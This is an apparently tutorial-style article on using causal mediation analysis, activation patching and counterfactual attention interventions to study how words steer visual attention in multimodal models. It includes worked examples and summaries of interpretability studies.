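# Causal mediation and counterfactual interventions on word and image attention in multimodal models

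## How words and image regions meet inside a multimodal model

A multimodal model takes an image and text as input and, in most designs, answers in text. If the image shows a red cup and a blue plate and the question is "What colour is the cup?", a competent model answers "red". Changing "cup" to "plate" changes the answer to "blue", even though the image is the same, because the noun determines which object the question is about.

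For this to work, the noun has to change what the model takes from the image, and that information has to change the answer. Either link can fail on its own. A model might single out the cup but still answer "white" because most cups in its training captions were white. It might also get the colour right through a process that an attention map does not show. Researchers test the links separately by intervening on a word, an image region or an internal quantity, holding the rest fixed as far as they can, and measuring what changes. An intervention is counterfactual if it sets a quantity to the value it would have had in another case, for instance by running the "cup" question with the attention weights from the "plate" question. Causal mediation analysis then divides a word's effect on the answer into the part that passes through such a quantity and the part that does not.

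### The attention computation

An image encoder first cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, the image token. The words become vectors as well. In every layer of the network each position then multiplies its current vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. How much of another position's value it takes in depends on how well its own query matches that position's key. For all positions at once, with one row per position:

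A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M), output = AV

The length of the query and key vectors is d. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so the weights in each row of A are never negative and add up to one. The mask M holds 0 where a position may attend to another and minus infinity where it may not. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, no information passes through a masked link. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head performs this computation with its own matrices, and the layer adds up the results. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that attention is the only module that moves information between positions. The rest of the layer processes each position separately.

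In a small example, one attention head compares one word position with three image tokens, for a red cup, a blue plate and a bare table. The query and key vectors have four entries, so √d is 2. The word "cup" produces the query (2, 0, 0, 0), and the three keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The dot products are 4, 0 and 0, so the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0. Exponentiating these gives 7.39, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.79 for the cup token and 0.11 for each of the others. If each token's value is a single number for colour, +1 for the cup, −1 for the plate and 0 for the table, the word position receives 0.79 − 0.11 = 0.68, which is mostly red. The word "plate", with the query (0, 2, 0, 0), receives −0.68. If a mask blocks attention from the word "cup" to the cup token, the plate and table tokens each get a weight of 0.5, and the word receives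 −0.5, which is towards blue.

### Four arrangements

In this example, the noun changed only the query. Real models differ in what a word changes, so "a word steers visual attention" means different things in different designs.

Cross-attention models keep words and image in separate streams and connect them through dedicated layers, where positions in one stream query the other. In BLIP, a model for captioning and question answering, the two streams meet in the cross-attention layers of a text encoder, as Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* The image encoder finishes before any word comes in, so swapping "cup" for "plate" changes the queries but not the image's keys and values, as in the worked example.

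A bidirectional single-stream model such as VisualBERT puts image tokens and words into one sequence with no mask between them, so the word "cup" and the image patches can attend to each other. After one layer, the image tokens contain information from the question. The noun therefore affects keys and values as well as queries, and a shift in attention from cup to plate can have more than one cause. Two-way attention does not by itself make a model rely more on the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Frank and colleagues in which VisualBERT was less sensitive to missing visual input than ViLBERT, a cross-attention model.

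Decoder-only models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL also use one sequence, but with a causal mask, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In LLaVA the image tokens come before the question, so they can attend to earlier image tokens and any text before the image, but not to the question. An image token's vector after the first layer is therefore the same for every question. The next layer applies the same mask to these vectors, so its output for the image tokens is also the same, and this holds for every later layer. The cup token's keys and values at every layer are identical whether the question is about the cup or the plate.

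A question about the cup thus cannot make such a model form a more detailed vector for the cup. The words can change only what the noun, the question tokens after it, and the position where the answer begins draw from the image. If the prompt puts the question before the image, the image tokens can attend to the noun, so experiments on word order and attention in these models need to state the prompt's layout.

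Text-to-image generators reverse the direction of attention. In a diffusion model with cross-attention, such as Stable Diffusion, positions in the emerging image supply the queries, and the words of the prompt supply the keys and values. Softmax runs over the words, so each image position divides its weight among "red", "cup", "blue" and "plate". A map for "cup" shows the weight each image position gives that word, and these weights need not add up to one over the image. Changing a word changes the information available to the image positions, which produces a different picture rather than a different answer.

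### Reading an attention map

To draw an attention map for a model that answers in text, a researcher picks a word position and lays out its attention weights on the image tokens over the image. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, show such maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where much of the attention weight from the word "bird" falls on the patches with the bird. A model has many heads and layers, and researchers often average the weights over them, or over all the words of the question.

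Averaging attention over layers can hide how it changes with the prompt. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave a decoder-only model three prompts about the same image, which contained a menu board and a wall clock. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to the clock for a question about the time, and it spread out for a request to describe the image. In the early and final layers, it stayed on nearly the same few regions for all three prompts. This is only one example, but they also measured how much the most attended tokens overlap across prompts and found the same difference between the middle layers and the early and final ones.

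A shift in attention like the one from menu board to clock is evidence that the word affects attention over the image. It does not show whether the answer depended on the attention weights.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text argued over that question in 2019. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then make a prediction through one attention layer.

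Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. To test agreement, they ranked words by attention and by the gradient of the output with respect to each word, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On two collections of film reviews, τ averaged 0.34 to 0.44, and in one class of a newsgroup task it was 0.07. With an encoder that processes each word separately, τ was 0.60 or higher on all of these tasks. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes each word with its neighbours before attention is applied, so the weight at a position applies to a mixture of words. Image tokens have the same problem, since patches exchange information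 inside the image encoder.

Jain and Wallace then kept the trained networks and altered only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found such weights. In one negative film review, moving the weight from "waste" to "was" left the predicted score at 0.01. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for patients with diabetes in a set of hospital discharge notes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

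Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search had too much freedom. It looked for new weights separately for each text and independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so it had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. They added that a second sufficient explanation does not make the first one false. In their own tests, they first checked whether the models needed attention at all. On two news tasks, models with uniform weights scored almost as well as the originals (0.960 against 0.964 on one task). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks because attention can hardly explain a prediction that does not need it. They also trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary.

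Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a whole adversarial model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention distant from the original's. This succeeded, though less dramatically than the text-by-text search. On the diabetes task, an adversary equalled the original's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.775 with clearly different weights. But the weights of such adversaries were much less useful to a simple network that handles one word at a time. It scored 0.503 on diabetes with them, against 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with uniform ones, so the original weights had picked up something about which words matter.

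The two papers agree on the facts more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that adversarial weights exist and that this should concern anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction, but they defend attention as a plausible account. Jain and Wallace concede that their altered weights may be unlikely under the trained attention module. Neither result transfers directly to a multimodal transformer, where many heads act in each layer and later layers can make up for a change in an earlier one. The method of replacing the weights and checking the output does transfer, as does the requirement that the model could have produced the replacement weights.

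Translation is closer to image description, because the model writes words one at a time. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) changed the attention weights for one output word at a time in a German-English system. They shuffled the weights, made them uniform, or removed the weight on the most attended source word. At least one of these changes left the output word the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. Keeping only the most attended source position preserved 83% of content words. Attention therefore mattered much more for words that depend on the source than for words that the sentence so far already predicts. Captions presumably divide in the same way, with "cup" depending on the image and "of" mostly on the language prior, which is what the model would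 produce from the words alone.

Studies of text-only models have repeatedly found that attention weights don't reliably show what a model uses. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) erased parts of the representation, measured the effect, and found that attention weights were only noisy predictors of importance. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the model was told not to produce a certain word. When that word was hardest to suppress, attention to its mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied.

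### Attention sinks

Vision-language models provide a cleaner case of heavy attention with little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found a few image tokens that receive large attention weights whatever the word being processed. In one picture, the attention maps for "knife" and "cup" both highlight the same irrelevant patches, mostly background. Language models were already known to have such attention sinks in text, typically the token that marks its beginning. The visual sinks also have extreme values in the same few coordinates of the internal vector.

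Kang and colleagues then blocked the text positions from attending to these visual sinks, and performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced it markedly. The worked example shows how a sink can receive high weight and have little effect. If the bare table's score rises from 0 to 4, the table takes 87% of the weight for the word "cup", but it still contributes nothing because its value is 0. An attention map shows only the weights, whereas the word position receives each value multiplied by its weight.

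Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten recent models and found strong visual sinks in seven. These sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention within the image, and their keys pointed in the same direction as the key of the text sink. Removing that direction from a sink's key reduced its share of the attention to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. Writing the direction into eight arbitrary image tokens gave those tokens more than 90% of the attention within the image. Few studies of attention maps have tested both whether removing a proposed cause eliminates the effect and whether adding it produces the effect.

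Removing the sinks changed accuracy by at most three points in the four strongly affected models whose layers can all read the whole prompt, and the freed attention went back to the text sink. The attention map changed a great deal. Before the removal, the most attended image token never lay on the object in question, but afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. Attention to the object had not risen; it ranked first in those images only because the sinks no longer outranked it.

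The Gemma-4 models are an exception, so not every sink can be treated as empty. Most of their layers attend only to a limited window of recent positions, and the question is usually too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but they carry values of ordinary size, and editing them changed the output.

Findings also conflict on whether language models use sinks that begin in the image encoder. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced image tokens with unusually large vectors from the encoder into LLaVA's language model, where they drew about seven times as much attention as the rest. The extreme values in these tokens were in different coordinates from those of the sinks Kang and colleagues described. Models given only these tokens as visual input did well on questions about the whole scene, but they answered questions about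 local detail better without them. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), Choi and colleagues reported a similar trade-off between scene-level content and precise local evidence. However, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of the encoder's sinks, judging by the attention they receive. Luo and colleagues have the better kind of evidence because they changed the input and measured the answers. Still, a model that can answer from these tokens alone may not rely on them when it has the whole image.

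Deleting the sinks from a map also doesn't make the rest of it reliable. Changing a sink's score doesn't change the ratios among the other tokens' weights, so in the worked example the cup keeps 7.39 times the weight of the plate, however much the table takes. But *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) finds that ordinary image and question tokens also have components along the sink's key direction, some positive and some negative, and that these influence how the tokens compete with one another. Part of the contrast between cup and plate may come from these components, even after the sinks are deleted.

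### Strong attention in layers that the answer does not need

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch at the level of whole layers. They tested models that process video with sound, chiefly the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, on multiple-choice questions about people speaking. They measured attention from the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer letter. This attention went mainly to text through most of the network, but attention to the video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high to the end. If attention showed which inputs the model uses, this pattern would mean that the model uses the video just before it answers.

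The jump came from a small number of video tokens, generally the first in a frame, with the extreme values typical of attention sinks. Suharitdamrong and colleagues then masked the video from layer 31 onwards. When the last position could not attend to the video, accuracy stayed at 42.24%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. When no text position could attend to video or sound, accuracy was 42.52%. The video information needed for the answers had therefore reached the text before layer 31.

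To find out where, they used attention knockout, which blocks chosen links in a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer dropped. Information from the video and sound moved into the question positions in the middle layers, then from there to the last position in the late layers. Blocking the direct links from video or sound to the last position had almost no effect. The model relied mainly on the video for questions answerable from the picture, and on both video and sound for questions about what someone said.

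The causal mask probably explains this route, since the question comes after the video and can take in information from it. Results from a different layout support this explanation. When the prompt gave four candidate images or sounds, then the question, then a reference item to match, the reference took in information from both the candidates and the question. Information could flow from words to an image in this layout because the image came later. Information also flowed from the candidates through the letters of the answer options.

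In all of these experiments, the model answered with a single letter. Suharitdamrong and colleagues note that other work on audio-visual captioning found that sight and sound merge in the deep layers. They suspect that sinks explain part of that finding, but they acknowledge that a model writing a caption may route information differently in its late layers because it has to return to the image for each new object.

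## Direct and indirect effects, defined for a word, an attention map and an answer

Masking late layers, shuffling attention weights and swapping one noun for another all change a model's computation, and in each case researchers record the effect on the answer. These experiments measure different quantities, so two sound experiments on the same attention head can give different results. The definitions that distinguish these quantities come from epidemiologists, who faced the same problem when studying patients.

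### Origins in epidemiology

Someone who stops smoking may avoid a heart attack partly because their blood pressure falls and partly for other reasons. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate two such contributions. They showed that the most common method, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable (here blood pressure), can give a biased result. They also showed that randomising the exposure doesn't solve the problem, even in a crossover trial, where each patient spends a period under each treatment. They called the part that bypasses blood pressure the pure direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) uses the smoking example to explain this as the effect of stopping smoking if blood pressure had stayed at the value it would have had under continued smoking.

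Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), kept this definition but renamed it the natural direct effect, and also defined a natural indirect effect. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so some patients also take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. To measure the natural direct effect, a doctor would give the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at the amount they would take without the drug. To measure the natural indirect effect, the doctor would withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. A controlled direct effect compares taking the drug with not taking it while everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin.

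Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it keeps aspirin intake at its untreated level of zero, where the drug can't work. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero. The treatment still helps, because a treated patient takes both the drug and aspirin.

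### The effects of one word

In a multimodal model, the noun in the question can play the role of the drug, and the attention map over the image can play the role of the aspirin. Let Y(w, M(w′)) be the probability of a given answer when the question contains the word w and the model uses the attention map it computes for w′. If w and w′ are the same word, this is an ordinary run. If they differ, the researcher records the attention weights for the question containing w′ and substitutes them for the model's own weights while it processes the question containing w.

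The numbers in this example are made up. We use the same image of a red cup and a blue plate, and Y is the probability of "red".

| | Map for "cup" | Map for "plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Question names "cup" | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Question names "plate" | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Changing "plate" to "cup" has the following effects:

- Total effect, where the map responds to the new word: Y(cup, M(cup)) − Y(plate, M(plate)) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.
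- Natural direct effect, where the word changes but the old map stays: Y(cup, M(plate)) − Y(plate, M(plate)) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.
- Natural indirect effect, where the map changes but the old word stays: Y(plate, M(cup)) − Y(plate, M(plate)) = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.
- Total indirect effect, where the map changes under the new word: Y(cup, M(cup)) − Y(cup, M(plate)) = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. This equals the total effect minus the natural direct effect.
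- Controlled direct effect, where the word changes under a map m that the researcher chooses: Y(cup, m) − Y(plate, m).

The controlled direct effect depends on m. Suppose the researcher spreads attention evenly over the image, and "red" then has probability 0.45 for the cup question and 0.15 for the plate question. The controlled direct effect at this map is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. At the map for "cup" it is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and at the map for "plate" it is 0.20, the same as the natural direct effect. Pearl points out that an indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant can't stop the direct path from acting.

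### Inserting a map and removing it

The natural direct and natural indirect effects add up to 0.45, but the total effect is 0.70. The missing part is the interaction between the word and the map:

Y(cup, M(cup)) − Y(cup, M(plate)) − Y(plate, M(cup)) + Y(plate, M(plate)) = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.25

The natural indirect effect is also 0.25, by coincidence. The interaction is positive because replacing the plate's map with the cup's map raises the probability of "red" by 0.25 when the question names the plate, but by 0.50 when it names the cup. A model could behave like this if its later layers combine the colour that attention brought from the image with the noun itself, so that the colour red has a larger effect on the answer when the question is about the red object.

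A researcher who inserts the cup's map into the plate run would therefore attribute 0.25 of the 0.70 total effect, or 36%, to attention. Another who removes the cup's map from the cup run would attribute 0.50, or 71%, to it. Both results are correct, because inserting the map tests how far it alone can move the answer when the word has not changed, while removing it tests how much of the answer depends on it once the word has changed.

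Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For the change from "cup" back to "plate", the natural indirect effect is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, so the total effect of changing "plate" to "cup" is 0.20 − (−0.50) = 0.70. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of each effect, so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

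Transformers are not linear, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why interaction is so hard to avoid in them. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, so information can always go around any one attention head. Later layers then apply nonlinear functions to the sum. If δM is the change in the head's output when the input changes, and δB is the change in everything that bypasses the head, then

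|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · K

where K is the greatest curvature (the largest second derivative, in size) of the answer score between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the head or the bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers simply add the two contributions.

Interaction can also be negative, typically when something else in the model can do the mediator's job. With different fictitious figures, removing the cup's map might lower "red" only from 0.80 to 0.75, while inserting it into the plate run raises "red" from 0.10 to 0.70. The interaction would then be −0.55, and an experiment that only removed the map would nearly miss it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found a real case of this kind in GPT-2 small, a text-only model, on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Inserting one head's clean output into the corrupted run raised the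 right name's lead over the wrong one by 2.58. Removing the same output from the clean run cost only 0.29 of that lead. (These are differences in logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities.)

The names for these effects vary. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call the removal quantity (0.50 in the cup example) the "natural indirect effect" and the insertion quantity (0.25) the "pure indirect effect", whereas Pearl calls the insertion quantity the "natural indirect effect". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids this ambiguity by using "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". The formula is more reliable than the name because it shows which word stays fixed.

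### The move to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models in a study of gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. The cause was a word in the prompt, the mediators were neurons and attention heads, and the outcome was a ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

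For attention, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared a continuation that fits the nurse with one that fits the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he". To measure the part of the effect that passes through an attention head, they overwrote the pronoun's attention weights on the earlier words. This is the same operation as replacing the map in the cup example, but with words instead of image regions.

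Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads nearly added up to the total effect. For the effects to add up, a head's indirect effect has to be the same whichever pronoun is in the prompt. They tested this by plotting the effect with one pronoun against the effect with the other for all heads and examples, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 (R² = 0.78). Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues later attributed the near-additivity to the choice of words. Changing "she" to "he" moves the activations only a little, so both factors in their bound are small. These factors may not be small for "cup" and "plate", which direct the model to different objects.

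Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned the method into the three-run design that many patching studies still follow. In the clean run, the model completes a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" damages the prediction. A third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single internal vector to its clean value. With P for the probability of "Seattle":

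- total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- indirect effect = P(corrupted, with one state restored) − P(corrupted)

This indirect effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect for the change from the corrupted to the clean input. Over 1,000 statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one vector in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of them. Meng and colleagues set the direct effect aside because it was noisy and uninformative. That effect runs through everything except one vector, which is nearly the whole network.

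Studies of multimodal models have since adopted both designs. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) corrupts BLIP's input image with noise and restores one state at a time. Its score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, which in the cup example would be 0.25/0.70, or 0.36. A score of 1 means restoring one state fully recovers the answer.

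The mediator can be something outside the attention mechanism. In *See or Guess* (2024), Cao, Chen and colleagues treated the image as the cause of each word in a caption and the words already written as the mediator. For a photograph with a black poodle, they masked the dog and had the model write a new caption, "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field." They then measured how likely "black poodle" was after those words, once with the original image and once with the masked one. The difference is a natural direct effect of the image, because the earlier words are the same in both runs. The total effect also includes the effect of changing the earlier words, since words about a man training something make "poodle" more likely by themselves.

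Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the chosen mediator. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) removed gender information from the inputs of GLIP, an object detector that takes an image and a list of category names. They used attention heads as mediators. As they included heads from more layers, the indirect effect grew and the direct effect shrank. If the mediator includes every route from the word to the answer, the natural direct effect is zero by definition.

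### What each laboratory operation measures

The operations in the table are common in work on words and visual attention. In the patching rows, M stands for an internal activation instead of an attention map.

| Operation | Comparison | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the noun and let everything respond | Y(cup, M(cup)) − Y(plate, M(plate)) | Total effect |
| Put the cup's map into the plate run | Y(plate, M(cup)) − Y(plate, M(plate)) | Natural indirect effect |
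| Put the plate's map into the cup run and compare with the ordinary cup run | Y(cup, M(cup)) − Y(cup, M(plate)) | Total indirect effect |
| Put the plate's map into the cup run and compare with the ordinary plate run | Y(cup, M(plate)) − Y(plate, M(plate)) | Natural direct effect |
| Patch a clean activation into the corrupted run | Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted)) | Natural indirect effect |
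| Patch a corrupted activation into the clean run | Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)) | Total indirect effect |
| Knock out attention links for one question | Y(cup, M(cup)) − Y(cup, blocked map) | Effect of losing the links; not a natural effect |
| Steer attention for one question | Y(cup, steered map) − Y(cup, M(cup)) | Effect of the imposed map; not a natural effect |
| Fix the same map m for two nouns | Y(cup, m) − Y(plate, m) | Controlled direct effect at m |
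| Replace an activation with zero or an average | Y(cup, M(cup)) − Y(cup, replacement) | Effect of the replacement; not a natural effect |

As with editing the noun, editing the image measures a total effect of the image if the rest of the model is allowed to change in response.

Attention knockout doesn't isolate a natural effect because the blocked map is not the one the model would compute for another noun. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model's answer to this question depended on the blocked links, but not how much of the difference between "cup" and "plate" passes through them, since the answers to both questions might depend on them equally. Knocking out the same links for both nouns comes closer to a controlled direct effect. It gives exactly that effect only if it blocks all attention to the image, because after a partial knockout, softmax redistributes the weight over the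 remaining tokens in a way that still depends on the noun.

Steering has a similar limit. Comparing two nouns gives a controlled direct effect if the researcher overwrites the attention weights completely, because this fixes the map. The noun still influences the map if the researcher only adds a constant to some scores. But steering can imitate a natural counterfactual. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) shifted the keys of image patches by the average difference between two positions in the picture, so that a question about one object led the model to the other. The average comes from real runs, but the edited keys don't match those of any particular run, so the result only approximates a natural effect.

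Replacing an attention map and patching a head's output can also differ, because the output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. In a decoder-only model that receives the image before the question, changing the noun can't change the image tokens' value vectors, so the two operations are equivalent for the part of a head's output that comes from the image. They differ for the part that comes from the question's words, and in any experiment that changes the image.

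### The contrast score

Many recent mediation studies measure the outcome with two answers instead of one. Assouel and colleagues used such a score on Qwen2-VL. The model saw two objects and a caption that already named one of them, and it had to go on to describe the other. In the base run c, it gives the answer a. In the patched run c*, the output of one attention head at the last position comes from a run on another image, and the experimenters expect the answer a* if that head does what they think. With L for the logit of an answer, the score is

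s = [L(c*, a*) − L(c*, a)] − [L(c, a*) − L(c, a)]

The first bracket is the expected answer's lead over the original answer after patching, and the second is the same lead before patching. The score is therefore a natural indirect effect, on this lead, of changing the base image to the other image.

If "red" and "blue" were the only possible answers in the cup example, the lead of "red" would be ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Inserting the cup's map into the plate run moves the lead from −2.20 to −0.62, so s = 1.58. The total effect is 3.58, and removing the map from the cup run lowers the lead by 2.23. On this scale, insertion accounts for 44% of the total effect and removal for 62%, compared with 36% and 71% for probabilities. The interaction is therefore a smaller share of the total effect in logits than in probabilities, although the four runs are the same. Two studies should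 use the same scale if their results are to be compared for how much of an effect passes through attention.

One experiment by Assouel and colleagues shows why the total effect alone would not be enough. Their second image showed the same two objects in swapped positions. The caption named the same object for both images, so the correct answer did not change and the total effect on the answer should be about zero. But patching a head that passes on only the position of the object still to be described would direct the model to the wrong object in the base image. The expected answer a* was therefore the colour of the object that the caption had already named. An indirect effect can be large even if the total effect is zero, because the direct path cancels it in the ordinary run on the second image.

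Another limitation of the score is that it compares only two logits, so it can rise while a third answer's logit overtakes both. A researcher needs to check which answer the patched model gives.

### Counterfactuals that only a network can run

No clinical study can fill in all four cells of the cup table. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, researchers would have to treat the patient, who would then no longer be untreated. Statisticians get around this by assuming cross-world independence, which means that among patients with the same measured characteristics, the outcome under the drug and a given dose of aspirin is unrelated to the dose they would take without the drug. No trial can check this directly, because it concerns two situations that never occur together. Naimi (2014) describes a long debate over whether health researchers should estimate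 natural effects at all. Research on the problem continues, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) explores ways to rewrite these effects for vaccine studies, where antibodies are the mediator.

A trained network removes this obstacle because, as Vig and colleagues note, researchers can observe the same sentence under any intervention. They can run the cup question, store its attention map, then run the plate question with the same weights and image and insert the stored map. The 0.35 and 0.30 in the table would be measured directly, without assumptions about unobserved patients.

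The natural direct and natural indirect effects need not sum to the total effect, even when every run is available. *CausalPrune* (2026), a method for discarding image tokens to save computation, derives the total effect as their sum and justifies this by cross-world independence. That assumption helps to estimate the effects from data, but it doesn't remove interaction. In the cup example, the sum would be wrong by 0.25 even if all four probabilities were known exactly.

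A harder problem is that the mixed runs put the model into states that don't occur in ordinary runs. No question about this image makes the model process the word "cup" while attending exactly as it does for "plate". Its later layers were trained on states in which word and attention fit together, so a drop in "red" may partly reflect the unfamiliar combination rather than the loss of information about the cup. A map from a real run at least contains weights the model can produce, though not in this combination. Averages are worse because, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out, no input produces an activation averaged over many prompts, so a natural effect isn't even defined for it.

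Real models also have many mediators, and measuring them one at a time can mislead. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, while intervening on all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. On the name task, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that replacing the output of all 144 heads lowered the right name's lead by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the mechanism. The other heads increased the lead when those 26 were intact but reduced it when the 26 were replaced.

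One remedy is to hold other components fixed so that they can't compensate. Pearl had already defined path-specific effects, in which a change spreads along some paths while the others keep their old values. Meng and colleagues used this idea when they restored a vector but froze the later feed-forward modules at the same token in their corrupted state. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for backup heads. When heads were removed from GPT-2 with nothing else fixed, the backup group scored 0.74 and the primary group only 0.14, because the backups took over from the primary heads. Averaged over runs that also fixed various later components at their original values, the scores were 1.16 for the primary group and 0.60 for the backups. This corrects the ranking, but it measures what the heads would contribute if the rest of the model could not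 adapt, which differs from the drop in the intact model.

Finally, every effect is relative to a baseline. If the researcher replaces "cup" with "plate", both questions ask about an object in the picture, so a head that detects whether the named object is present would behave the same in both runs and show no effect. Replacing "cup" with "dog", which is not in the picture, would reveal it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found the same problem in the name task. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, a name still occurred twice, and heads that respond to repetition dropped out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompt used three different names, one of these heads ranked second. Removal and insertion also agreed more closely on the ranking of heads in GPT-2 small with swapped names (rank correlation 0.92) than with three different ones (0.51).

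With noise as the baseline, researchers need not choose a replacement word but must decide how strong to make the noise. Palit and colleagues multiplied the image vectors by random factors and tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30. With little noise, restoring a state is trivial because hardly anything is missing, and with a lot of noise, restoring one state can't bring the answer back. They settled on a standard deviation of 5 but could not explain why parts of BLIP differ in their sensitivity to noise or why more noise doesn't always lower performance.

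## Changing the words and measuring where the model looks

A researcher can measure how a word affects attention over the image by changing "cup" to "plate" and recording the attention map instead of the answer. The difference between the maps for the two words is the total effect of the word change on attention. Only some studies also test whether the answer depends on the new map.

### A pair of prompts and a box

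The design needs one image, two prompts that differ in one element, and a region whose location the researcher knows, usually from a box that an annotator drew around an object. The model processes the image with each prompt. The researcher takes the attention weights from the same position in both runs, such as the last word of the question or the position where the answer begins, and computes the box's share of the attention on the image:

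s = (weight on the image tokens in the box) / (weight on all image tokens)

For the cup's box, the effect of the noun is s for the cup question minus s for the plate question. In the worked example with three image tokens, this difference is 0.79 − 0.11 = 0.68. A real study averages it over many images.

The choice of denominator matters when prompts differ in length. Suppose the image receives 60% of a position's attention and the box receives 20% of that, or 12% of the total. If extra text reduces the weight on every other token by a quarter, the box's share of all attention drops to 9%, but its share of the attention on the image stays at 20%. A study of longer prompts therefore needs to measure the share within the image, and ideally also include a comparison prompt padded to the same length with neutral text.

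Larger boxes also collect more attention weight. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the weight in the target box by the average weight in random boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image, so a score of 1 is chance level. Fourteen models scored between 1.75 and 4.01 when they received one question at a time.

### Naming the object and describing it

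In an early comparison of this kind, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave nine versions of LLaVA three sorts of counting question: a general question ("How many objects are there?"), an object question ("How many people are in the picture?"), and a question with a broad word ("How many beings are there?"). Every answer was a single digit, so they could measure how much attention in each head went from the digit's position to the whole image and to the box for that question. They averaged over 5,700 samples and repeated the comparison with the box drawn on the image.

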